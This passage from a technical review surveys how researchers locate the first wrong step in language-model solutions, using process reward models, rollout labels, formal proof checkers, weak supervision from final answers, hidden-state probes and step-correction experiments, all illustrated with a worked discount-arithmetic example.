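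To label the steps, Gan and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each one and marked a step wrong if the success rate fell below 90% of its previous level, a rule they took from GenPRM. In the jacket problem, the step value falls from 0.90 to 0.60 at step 2, or 67% of its previous level, so this rule would catch the error that the usual hard rule misses. But with eight continuations, losing one success fails a step, because even a fall from eight to seven leaves 87.5%. If the true success rate stays at 50%, a sound step has a 40% chance of failing by chance alone. They therefore had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the steps too, and kept only solutions on which both sets of labels fully agreed.

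A proof checker gives the most exact location of a wrong step. It reads a proof in a formal language such as Lean and accepts a step only if it follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. When a step fails, the checker reports the line. The result does not depend on a model's ability to finish the problem or on a judge's opinion.

But most solutions are in ordinary language and must be translated into a formal version before a program can check them. A language model translating step 2 of the jacket solution might apply the discount correctly and write 80 − 20 = 60, which would silently correct the error. If it wrote only 80 + 20 = 100, the checker would accept the step because the arithmetic is true. The checker can find the error only if the formal version states that the reduced price is the original price *minus* the discount. The solver never wrote that, so the label depends on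 the translator's understanding of the problem.

The translator can also make a sound step fail by stating it badly or leaving out an assumption. If it translates each step faithfully 95% of the time, a ten-step solution has only a 60% chance of a fully faithful translation. Even with a good translation, a failed proof may mean only that the solver omitted some detail, so *LeanPRM* looks for the first unjustified step rather than the first false one. Chi and Wang avoid part of the problem by translating from formal to natural language. They assign the label while the reasoning is still formal, so a poor translation can make the text confusing but can't change what the prover checked.

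| Source | What fixes the label | Typical mistake | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The model's reading of the step, sometimes filtered by human labels or guided by a reference | Approving a plausible wrong step, especially one based on a misconception the judge shares | Whether the step is wrong when no outside evidence is available |
| Planted error | The place where researchers or a model made the edit | An edit that is harmless, debatable or in the wrong place | How often models make such errors by themselves |
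| Checking program | A calculation, a test run or a formal proof | Rejecting an unexpected but valid method, or checking a bad translation | Whether the formal version says what the solver meant |

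## Locating the step from final answers or without labels

Rollouts, judges and checking programs all label individual steps before anyone trains a PRM. Other methods skip this labeling. Most use only the final answers, which a program can mark right or wrong, so for the jacket solution the only outside evidence would be that $108 is wrong. Some use no labels at all.

### One label for a whole solution

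Multiple-instance learning deals with data whose labels describe groups of items rather than single items. A pathologist might mark a tissue slide as abnormal without marking the abnormal region. Researchers call the group a bag and its members instances, and a bag is positive if at least one instance is. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply this to written solutions in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. The solution is the bag, its prefixes are the instances, and "positive" means "contains an error". A PRM gives each prefix a probability of error, a pooling rule combines these into one probability for the solution, and training compares that probability with the solution's label.

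The obvious pooling rule, taking the highest probability, fails because the last prefix is the whole solution, so the PRM can evaluate that prefix and ignore the others. For the jacket solution, the scores 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same maximum as the correct scores 0, 1, 1, 1. When Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, it turned into an ORM, with scores on wrong solutions that stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped.

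Their alternative is a weighted average in which higher scores get more weight:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T p_T

wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)]

The temperature α controls how much the weights differ. As α approaches zero, the rule approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches the plain average. The table gives the pooled probability for three ways of scoring the jacket solution.

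| Scores for the four prefixes | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (final prefix only) | 1 | 0.980 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every prefix) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When α is 1, flagging only the final prefix fits the label "wrong" badly, so training raises the scores of earlier prefixes. Flagging every prefix fits the label best, even though step 1 is sound. Correct solutions counteract this because some that end in $64.80 also start with "The discount is $20", and flagging that step in them makes the fit worse.

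Jia and colleagues prove that this balance can recover the true prefix labels under three conditions:

1. A solution has the label "wrong" exactly when at least one of its prefixes is wrong.
2. Solutions have a maximum length.
3. For some fixed number M, and any set of correct prefixes, wrong solutions containing one of them are at most M times as common as right solutions containing one.

For a small enough α, the expected loss then has a unique minimum at the true labels, apart from prefixes that never occur. The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum.

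The main experiments used an α of 1, and nothing shows that this is small enough. Jia and colleagues chose it by trying 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has human step labels. In two other experiments, the best values were 0.2 and 0.03. Anyone applying the method to new material would therefore need some solutions with known error locations.

Training can also reinforce an early wrong guess. Suppose α is 0.2 and the PRM gives the jacket prefixes error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, which pool to 0.50. Raising the second score would shift weight away from the fourth and lower the pooled probability. Ordinary training would therefore lower the second score, even though step 2 is the wrong step. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants in each update. In a controlled test, this change raised average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

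The main comparison is between versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model trained in several ways on the Math-Shepherd solutions. Weighted pooling uses only the final answers. PQM learns to rank steps and uses rollout labels to estimate where the first error is.

| Method | GSM8K errors located | Correct GSM8K solutions passed | Omni-MATH errors located | Correct Omni-MATH solutions passed | Average F1 |
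|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted pooling | 51.2% | 91.7% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 40.2 |
| PQM | 39.1% | 96.4% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 38.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 51.2% | 40.4% | 24.1% | 26.1% | 32.5 |
| Hard rollout labels | 42.5% | 97.4% | 4.2% | 91.3% | 27.8 |

Weighted pooling has the best average and needs no rollouts, but its lead comes from the easier problems, and PQM did better on both olympiad-level sources. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, weighted pooling scored 37.6 and the next best method scored 30.9.

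One solution multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The PRM gave this wrong step a probability of 0.99, and gave the two steps before it 0.14 and 0.07.

The comparison depends heavily on the training data. Jia and colleagues report a score of 29.1 for SCAN, about half of what Ding and colleagues had reported after training a model from the same family on their own solutions. Weighted pooling works better on the Math-Shepherd solutions, but the choice of solutions may matter more than the pooling rule.

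### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Final answers violate the first condition whenever a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the correct answer. The ProcessBench annotators rarely found such solutions for grade-school problems but often did for olympiad problems.

To test the method without this problem, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and labeled each one only by whether annotators had found an error in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these labels scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the score of the same model trained on the full step labels. However, most solutions in PRM800K stop at their first error, and for those solutions a label for the whole solution is also a label for its last step. The result would be more impressive if the training solutions continued past their first error.

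They then replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones, still labelled "correct", and F1 fell only to 62.0. However, on olympiad problems, well over 20% of solutions labelled "correct" by their final answers are faulty. The replacements were also ordinary faulty solutions, whereas naturally mislabelled solutions contain mistakes that still allow a correct final answer, such as a false reason for a true result. A PRM trained repeatedly on such mistakes labelled "correct" may learn to accept them, and a test with random replacements would not detect this.

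Final-answer labels also change what the theorem identifies. Suppose a prefix counts as wrong only if its step value is zero, meaning that the models that wrote the training solutions never reach the right answer from it. Every wrong-answer solution contains such a prefix, because the complete solution is one, and no right-answer solution does. The first condition therefore holds exactly under this definition. For a single prefix with step value v, the third condition requires

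(1 − v) / v ≤ M, or v ≥ 1 / (M + 1).

With M at 9, for example, every nonzero step value must be at least 0.10. If the third condition holds in full, the unique minimum lies at the zero-value labels, which are the hard labels that unlimited rollouts would produce. In the jacket example, the step value first reaches zero at step 4, so a perfectly trained PRM would flag step 4. Actual training with an α of 1 may produce a PRM that flags a step closer to the false one, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

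### Scores hidden in an outcome model

An implicit PRM gets step scores from a model that researchers train only on outcomes. Yuan and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model:

step score = β × log(probability of the step under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The score of a solution is the sum of its step scores. Training raises this sum for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones. β is a fixed scale factor. After training, the step scores take little extra computation.

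Because the solution's score is a sum, a wrong answer lowers every step score in the solution equally. Jia and colleagues argue that the model therefore cannot distinguish a false step from the correct steps before it. This claim is too strong, because training covers many solutions. Solutions with right answers raise the score of "the discount is $20" and those with wrong answers lower it, while the false addition appears mostly in solutions with wrong answers. The method assumes that false steps end up with the lowest scores as a result.

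In their test, the implicit PRM located as many GSM8K errors as weighted pooling and twice as many Omni-MATH errors, but it rejected most correct solutions. It flags too much at the chosen threshold, so its scores may still contain information about location despite its low F1. Gadetsky and colleagues note that the method treats scores for partial solutions as estimates of future reward. These scores are therefore closer to step values than to judgements of correctness.

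### Searching over hidden marks

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, treat the correctness of each step as a hidden true-or-false mark. They look for the set of marks that best explains the known right answer. A language model supplies two probabilities, and their product scores a set of marks v:

R(v) = P(v, given the problem and solution) × P(right answer, given the problem, solution and v)

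By Bayes' rule, R(v) is proportional to the probability of the marks given the right answer. Four steps allow 16 sets of marks, but 13 steps allow 8,192, so Kim and colleagues search instead of checking them all. Their method, veracity search, builds a starting set one step at a time and then repeats three operations:

1. Choose a step at random and flip its mark.
2. Calculate R for the new set.
3. Keep the change if R rises. If R falls, keep it with a probability equal to the new R divided by the old one.

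These are called single-bit Metropolis updates. Suppose the current marks for the jacket solution are true, true, false, false. With invented probabilities of 0.10 for the marks and 0.02 for the answer $64.80, R is 0.002. If marking step 2 false changes these probabilities to 0.08 and 0.10, R rises to 0.008 and the search keeps the change. It would accept the reverse change with probability 0.25. Occasionally accepting changes that lower R helps the search escape from a poor set of marks, and Kim and colleagues make such changes rarer over 200 rounds.

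The method assumes that more accurate marks make the right answer more probable. To test this, the researchers scored all 128 sets of marks for seven-step solutions. The correlation between R and agreement with the true marks was 0.56 to 0.74 on ProntoQA, a set of generated logic puzzles about invented creatures, and 0.67 to 0.79 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions.

The next table gives the average share of steps that the search marked correctly. The last column gives the same figure for the best of four methods that show the model the right answer and ask it to mark the steps directly.

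| Model | ProntoQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | GSM8K, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

These figures are not comparable with first-error F1. Kim and colleagues planted errors in the GSM8K solutions so that exactly half the steps in each were wrong, which means approving every step would score 0.50. A method can also mark a high share of steps correctly but have a much lower chance of identifying the first error, as in Chi and Wang's tests.

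The planted errors also differ from natural ones. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner uses 3, then 4, and sells the remaining 9. The altered solution gives the successive totals as 17, 12 and 10, and then the number left to sell as 9. Kim and colleagues count the 9 as correct because it was in the original solution, although it contradicts the 10 before it. A model that had made the earlier mistakes itself would probably have carried the 10 forward.

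Kim and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is harder for the search because marking a statement false in ProntoQA also corrects it, since its negation must be true, whereas marking "80 + 20 = 100" false does not supply the $60 needed to reach the answer. The search may also work less well when the model can solve an easy problem without reading the solution, because the probability of the right answer then hardly changes with the marks, and R mostly reflects how the model itself rates the steps.

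They also tried the search on natural errors in ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA solutions, using GPT-4.1's labels as the standard. On ProntoQA, the search marked 92% of steps correctly and got every step right in 50% of solutions. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 86% and 59%. They did not run this test on GSM8K.

The search needs the right answer, which is unavailable when a monitor checks a new solution. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the search's marks without seeing the answer. After training on 5,000 ProntoQA solutions, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified about 95% of planted errors and correct steps in new puzzles. Negating the statements that the 4-billion-parameter version flagged in natural ProntoQA solutions raised final accuracy from 71.2% to 73.0%. Using a prompted model's marks instead lowered it to 69.7%.

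### How much a step helps to predict the answer

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure whether each step makes the right answer easier to predict. They train a supervisor model to predict that answer directly from a partial solution. The information gain at step j is

log P(right answer, given the solution up to step j) − log P(right answer, given the solution up to step j − 1).

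Suppose the supervisor assigns $64.80 a probability of 0.20 after reading the problem, 0.30 after step 1, 0.15 after step 2 and 0.05 after step 3. The gains are then 0.58, −1 and −1.58 bits. Step 2 is the first without a positive gain, so the method would select it. As with step values, the largest fall comes at step 3, so a rule based on the largest fall would select step 3 instead.

The theory behind the measure assumes that a model can carry out only operations it could have learned from its training data, and that the output of a wrong operation doesn't help predict the results of the right one. Under these assumptions, Ton and colleagues prove that once a solution needs an operation the model can't carry out, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the right answer. The theorem does not cover slips, where the model has the ability but fails to use it. A consistent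 mistake can also break the second assumption. If a model always gets a sum one too high, its result still makes the right answer easy to predict.

A gain of zero doesn't prove that a step is wrong either, because a true step may only repeat the problem, as "The price before the discount is $80" does. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from any step of an arithmetic solution, since the problem already determines the answer. Positive gains appear because the supervisor cannot do the whole calculation at once, so they depend on the supervisor's capability.

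Ton and colleagues report that their method detects failures better than an ORM and Math-Shepherd on toy arithmetic, GSM8K and PRM800K, with fewer false positives. Their main measure averages the gain for one kind of step over many problems. This helps a developer find out whether a model can add, for example, but locating the wrong step in a single solution requires using the gain from that solution alone, which is noisier.

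### Errors that later steps repair

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses outcome labels together with a small number of human step labels. Its PRM estimates two probabilities at each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier one. The probability that the reasoning is valid after a step is

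valid now = valid before × (1 − break) + invalid before × repair.

Suppose the break probabilities for the jacket solution are 0.02, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, and the repair probabilities for steps 2 to 4 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The probability of validity starts at 1 and becomes 0.98, 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44 after steps 1 to 4. Because the final answer is wrong, training pushes the PRM to lower the last figure, and this correction passes back through the formula to every step.

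The correction is strongest where the PRM already assigns a high break probability. In this example, about 80% of the correction towards higher break probabilities goes to step 2. If the PRM had assigned the high probability to step 3 instead, most of the correction would have gone there. Outcome labels can therefore reinforce a wrong guess about where the error is as well as a right one. The human labels help the PRM assign high break probabilities to the right steps.

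A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and a larger set of outcome labels scored 65.8 on ProcessBench. It scored 61.8 when the researchers stopped the outcome labels from affecting the earlier steps, and 64.5 when they removed the possibility of repair. An LLM judge had helped filter the outcome data so that right answers usually came with valid reasoning, but this filtering makes the labels depend partly on the judge's assessments.

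The validity score differs slightly from the first-error rule. If a solver adds the discount at step 2 and corrects the mistake at step 3, the reasoning becomes valid again, but step 2 is still the first error.

### Verdicts without an answer key

Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor final answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a language model gives each sign. They then substitute these probabilities for the PRM scores in the formula for the first error and score each position by the logarithm of the result.

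A model used in this way is still only a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues add joint scoring, which places several marked solutions in one sequence so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then train a PRM to propose error positions with a high joint score. The trained PRM reads each solution separately.

| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
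|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as judge, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The average rises from about 37 to about 48. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the gain, but the judge they compared against also had no extra training. Training a PRM on scores for single solutions would separate the effect of joint scoring from that of training. The result is still below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from a smaller model with human labels, and Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may lag behind supervised ones at locating errors.

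The method assumes that true verdicts are more consistent with each other than false ones. During development, Gadetsky and colleagues found an exception. The joint score became very high when the verdicts placed every solution's error at the same position, regardless of where the errors were, so they added a correction for this pattern. A misconception that the model applies systematically would be harder to detect, because the resulting verdicts would also be consistent with each other.

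Sampled solutions can also provide evidence without an answer key. Suppose a model solves the jacket problem ten times, and seven solutions give a reduced price of $60 while three give $100. The three first differ from the majority at step 2. Treating step 2 as their error assumes that solutions agree on correct steps but make different mistakes. Li and Zhang's K-STaR relies on a similar assumption.

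More samples help only if the model usually gets the step right. If it wrongly adds the discount 60% of the time, the majority is wrong in 75% of groups of 11 solutions, and more often in larger groups. A valid but uncommon method, such as adding the tax first, can also look like an error.

### What outcome labels can determine

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) presents a theoretical case for outcome labels in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to find a good policy, or rule for choosing the next step. Under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcome rewards may take more data than learning from step rewards, but only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Coverage means that the kinds of steps a good policy would take appear often enough in the training data to learn from.

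A model can learn a good policy without finding the false step, because different step rewards can add up to the same total. Suppose every solution that adds the discount ends in the wrong answer, and every other solution ends in the right one.

| Reward rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise adding the discount | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Penalise the wrong final total | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

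Both rules fit all the outcomes and teach the policy to subtract the discount. More solutions of the same kind would not show which rule is right, just as more records could not separate two skills that always occurred together. If some solutions go back and correct the addition, the outcomes do distinguish the rules, but they favour the second. Adding the discount no longer guarantees failure, so the first rule fits only if it also rewards the correction.

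The paper also proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. In a written solution, the advantage of a step is its progress, the change it makes to the step value. A reward optimal for learning the policy would therefore penalize step 3 of the jacket solution most, rather than the false step.

The experiments on break and repair probabilities show a similar difference between choosing solutions and locating errors. Without human step labels, the PRM picked a correct answer from a set of samples 74.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% with them, but its ProcessBench score was 56.2 instead of 65.8. Training a policy with outcome labels alone also gave lower average accuracy, 61.6% instead of 65.4%. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much more data outcome labels need but doesn't guarantee equal results from a fixed amount.

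## Evidence from hidden states and from repairing the step

Anyone with access to the model that wrote a solution can also examine the model's internal activations, or change a step and see what the model does next. Both methods can reveal things about the failure that the text and the final answer do not, but neither has yet proved reliable for finding the false step.

### What a probe reads

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from these numbers while the language model stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

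What the probe learns depends on its training labels. If the only label for the jacket solution is that $108 is wrong, all four steps get the same label, and the probe learns to recognise solutions that will fail. It may do this well without distinguishing step 2 from the other steps.

### Probes for the decisive step

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can find the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. They used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each. For the wrong solutions, they estimated step values from 4 to 16 rollouts at about every second step, and then calculated

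best reachable value at step t = the highest step value at step t or any later step of the same solution.

The decisive step, called the PIT step, is the first one where this value is 0.1 or less. In the jacket solution, with hypothetical step values of 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 and 0, the decisive step is step 3. Including later steps prevents a temporary dip from counting. If the values were 0.90, 0.05, 0.60 and 0, the decisive step would be step 4, because the solution recovered after step 2. Since the definition depends on whether the solution can still recover, a probe that found every decisive step could still miss the false step.

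Many failures have no decisive step. In 56% of the smaller model's wrong solutions and 53% of the larger one's, the best reachable value was already 0.1 or less before the first step. Another 5% and 9%, respectively, were near misses, which were still recoverable at the last point tested. Slightly under 40% of each model's wrong solutions had a decisive step.

The researchers trained probes on three kinds of labels: final answers, rollout success rates, and the decisive step itself. They compared each probe with a "length rule", which ignores the hidden states and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. This is a strong baseline because decisive steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through. The table gives the share of solutions in which each method came within two steps of the decisive step.

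| Model | Probe's training labels | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Decisive step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B | Rollout success rates | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| 4B | Final answers | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| 8B | Rollout success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the length rule. Even a hit is not very precise, because each step has at least 400 tokens and a margin of two steps on either side covers about 2,000 tokens.

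The average of five of the probes trained on the decisive step scored 2.6 points above the length rule, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With a different weighting in training, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about where the decisive step is that solution length does not. Subhnil and colleagues note that the labels are noisy because they come from few rollouts, and that in about half the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. Their result is limited to these probes, two adjacent layers and one model family, so a better probe might still succeed.

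The probe trained on final answers was better at predicting whether an answer was right, with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the solution contains checks or revisions, reached 0.78 and 0.77. For the larger model, the probe's predicted chance of success was only half a percentage point lower at the decisive step than at other steps in similar positions. For the smaller model, there was no detectable difference.

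Training a probe differently can also reverse how it ranks failed solutions. For the larger model, the probe trained on final answers usually predicted a higher chance of success for solutions with a decisive step than for near misses. A probe trained partly on rollout rates, using hidden states from the same layers, usually predicted a higher chance for near misses. The two probes also differed in other ways, so their labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

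### Predicting failure from the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that a probe can predict failure from the first step alone. (This is a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who introduced implicit PRMs.) They trained logistic regressions on solutions to 100 MATH problems to predict whether the final answer was right. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state after the first step gave an AUC of 0.787, with a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840, on a sample of only 89 solutions.

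The paper describes this as 98% of the performance on complete solutions, which had an AUC of 0.800 in the same comparison. Its headline result for complete solutions is 0.95, on a separate set of 200 problems. The first step gives about 64% of that result's improvement over chance.

Predicting failure after step 1 does not mean that step 1 is wrong. By then, the model has processed the whole problem, so the probe may have learned to recognise hard problems. It could also detect a tendency to make a certain mistake later. If a model often adds discounts instead of subtracting them, a probe might correctly predict failure right after "The discount is $20", even though that step is true. A localiser that picked the first step with a high failure score would then choose step 1. This could happen often with Qwen2.5-3B, because the probe's average scores for right and wrong solutions differed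 most at the first step.

Yuan and colleagues tried to rule out problem difficulty as an explanation by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average failure score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, but only 18 problems had both kinds. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was just 0.05. They ran this check on complete solutions, so difficulty may still explain much of the first-step result.

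They also argue that the error doesn't show in the text, because a classifier based on the words of the first step had an AUC of only 0.59. But that classifier used only word frequencies, and a careful reader might notice more.

They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers in four ways:

1. They removed the "error direction" that the probe had found from the hidden states during generation. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
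2. They generated 12 solutions and picked the one with the lowest failure score. The 3-billion-parameter model got 62% right this way, compared with 75% by majority vote.
3. They asked the model to revise its solution. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only those known to be wrong raised it by 1.
4. They copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal blend of the two sets of states reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

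The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments show that these interventions are poor ways to correct a solution, but they are weaker evidence that the signal plays no causal role. Overwriting half of a hidden state could disrupt almost any computation, including one that depends on the signal. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The increase may be noise, since the percentages reported for this model are consistent with a sample of only 15 problems.

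### Tracing the computation behind a step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, from researchers at Meta, looks at how a model's internal components influence one another as it writes a step. Unlike the two probe studies, it uses labels for the correctness of individual steps. The method has four stages:

1. Replace one type of component in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, which imitates the original but has only a few active features at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as multiplication.
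2. For each step, draw an attribution graph that shows which features and words influenced the model's output, and how strongly.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The table gives the AUC for this classifier and for two comparisons. The last column shows how many correct steps the graph classifier rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

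| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method tested | Logistic regression on hidden states | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The logistic regression judged steps barely better than chance, although Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of probe to predict wrong answers with an AUC of 0.95. The models and data differ, but the contrast suggests that a probe that works well on whole answers may not work well on single steps.

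A classifier with an AUC of 0.92 on single steps can still be poor at locating errors. Suppose an arithmetic solution goes wrong at step 5. To locate the error with the threshold from the last column, the classifier would have to accept four correct steps and then reject the fifth. If its mistakes were independent, it would do this only 0.63⁴ × 0.95, or about 15%, of the time. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Comparing the classifier with a rule based only on a step's position would also be useful, because the length rule did so well against Subhnil and colleagues' probes.

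The patterns the classifier learned did not transfer well between tasks. Its AUC on GSM8K was 0.57 after training on arithmetic expressions and 0.44, worse than chance, after training on true-or-false expressions. Training on all three tasks together gave 0.71.

For the two generated tasks, a Llama 3.3 70B judge and a program had to agree on each label. For GSM8K, the judge supplied the labels and the researchers reviewed a subset. In a check of about 700 steps from the generated tasks, people agreed with the judge 84% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.26 because wrong steps were rare. Most disagreements concerned steps after the first error, which the final dataset leaves out.

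The graphs also helped the researchers repair individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then calculated 7 × 14 = 98 before adding the remaining 7. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and that step's graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

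These interventions are more specific than those Yuan and colleagues tried, because each changes one identifiable feature at the faulty step. But two successes do not show how often this works. Suppressing the multiplication feature would push the model towards addition whatever had caused the mistake. A fuller test would suppress other active features at the same step, and would suppress the multiplication feature at steps where multiplying is right. The method also takes too much computation to be a practical verifier, as the researchers acknowledge.

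### Correcting a step at a known location

Researchers can also change the written solution instead of the activations. Tyen and colleagues did this with BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple reasoning task. They first asked five models, including PaLM 2, to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.9% when it gave a quick verdict on each step and 39.8% when it read the whole solution at once.

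GPT-4 scored 43.4% when it reasoned in writing before each verdict, lower than when it gave quick verdicts. Tyen and colleagues found that, across the models they compared, longer checking led to more false alarms on solutions without a mistake. They suggest that each extra check is another chance to find a fault that isn't there.

They then ran the correction test described earlier, in which PaLM 2 restarted either from the true location of the error or from a random step. It sampled replacements for that step until one differed from the original, up to a limit of eight.

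The next table shows the results for solutions that originally had a wrong answer. It also gives the localisation accuracy of GPT-4 and of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, as reported by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

| Task | First error located: GPT-4 | First error located: o3 | Answers corrected: true location | Answers corrected: random location |
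|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues concluded that language models could correct reasoning errors but not find them. For these tasks, the claim that models can't find errors is now out of date. On average, o3 located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 84% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4, and newer models may well do better. The low score on sorting words is surprising because human annotators agreed almost perfectly on that task.

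A practical system has to find the wrong step itself before revising it. To see how accurate it would need to be, Tyen and colleagues simulated localisers with set accuracies. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers that revision corrected exceeded the share of right answers it spoiled once the localiser was 60% to 70% accurate. They also trained a small PaLM 2 on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. It located between 6% and 38% of the errors, which beat prompting a larger PaLM 2 on four tasks but was far too low for this purpose.

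Knowing that an answer is wrong seems to help less than knowing where the error is. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, revising only the wrong solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to 61%, so it repaired about 2.5% of its wrong answers. PaLM 2 repaired between 18% and 44% when it was told where the error was. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

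### What a successful repair shows

Replacing a step can lead to the right answer even when the original step was correct, because the model also rewrites everything after that step and may correct a later error. For example, if the model restarts the jacket solution from step 1, it might open with "the customer pays 75% of the price" and reach $64.80, even though the original first step, "The discount is $20", was true.

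The chance that a repair succeeds is roughly the step value of the text the model keeps. Suppose the model solves the jacket problem 85% of the time from scratch, and the other step values are the ones given earlier.

| Step replaced | Text kept | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The problem only | 0.85 |
| Step 2 (the false step) | Step 1 | 0.90 |
| Step 3 | Steps 1 and 2 | 0.60 |
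| Step 4 | Steps 1 to 3 | 0.10 |

If a localiser wrongly named step 1, repairs from that step would still reach the right answer 85% of the time. To test whether the localiser's choices are informative, researchers need to compare repairs from the steps it names with repairs from random steps, using the same number of samples. In this example, repairs from a random step would succeed 61% of the time.

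Tyen and colleagues' results show why the control is necessary. On logical deduction, restarting at a random step corrected 21.6% of the wrong answers. With about eight steps per solution, roughly one in eight of those restarts should have hit the true location by chance, which means that restarting at any other step corrected about 19%. Restarting at the true location corrected 36.9%, so the location clearly matters. But without a comparison, a repair rate of 19% could have looked like evidence that a localiser was working.

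A localiser can beat randomly chosen steps without being good at finding false ones. In the jacket example, always choosing step 1 would beat the random control by 24 points, because restarting there discards the whole solution, including the error. A stricter control would choose random steps with the same distribution of positions as the localiser's choices. Tyen and colleagues did something similar in their simulation, where they drew the wrong locations from the distribution of true error locations.

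### Inserting a wrong step

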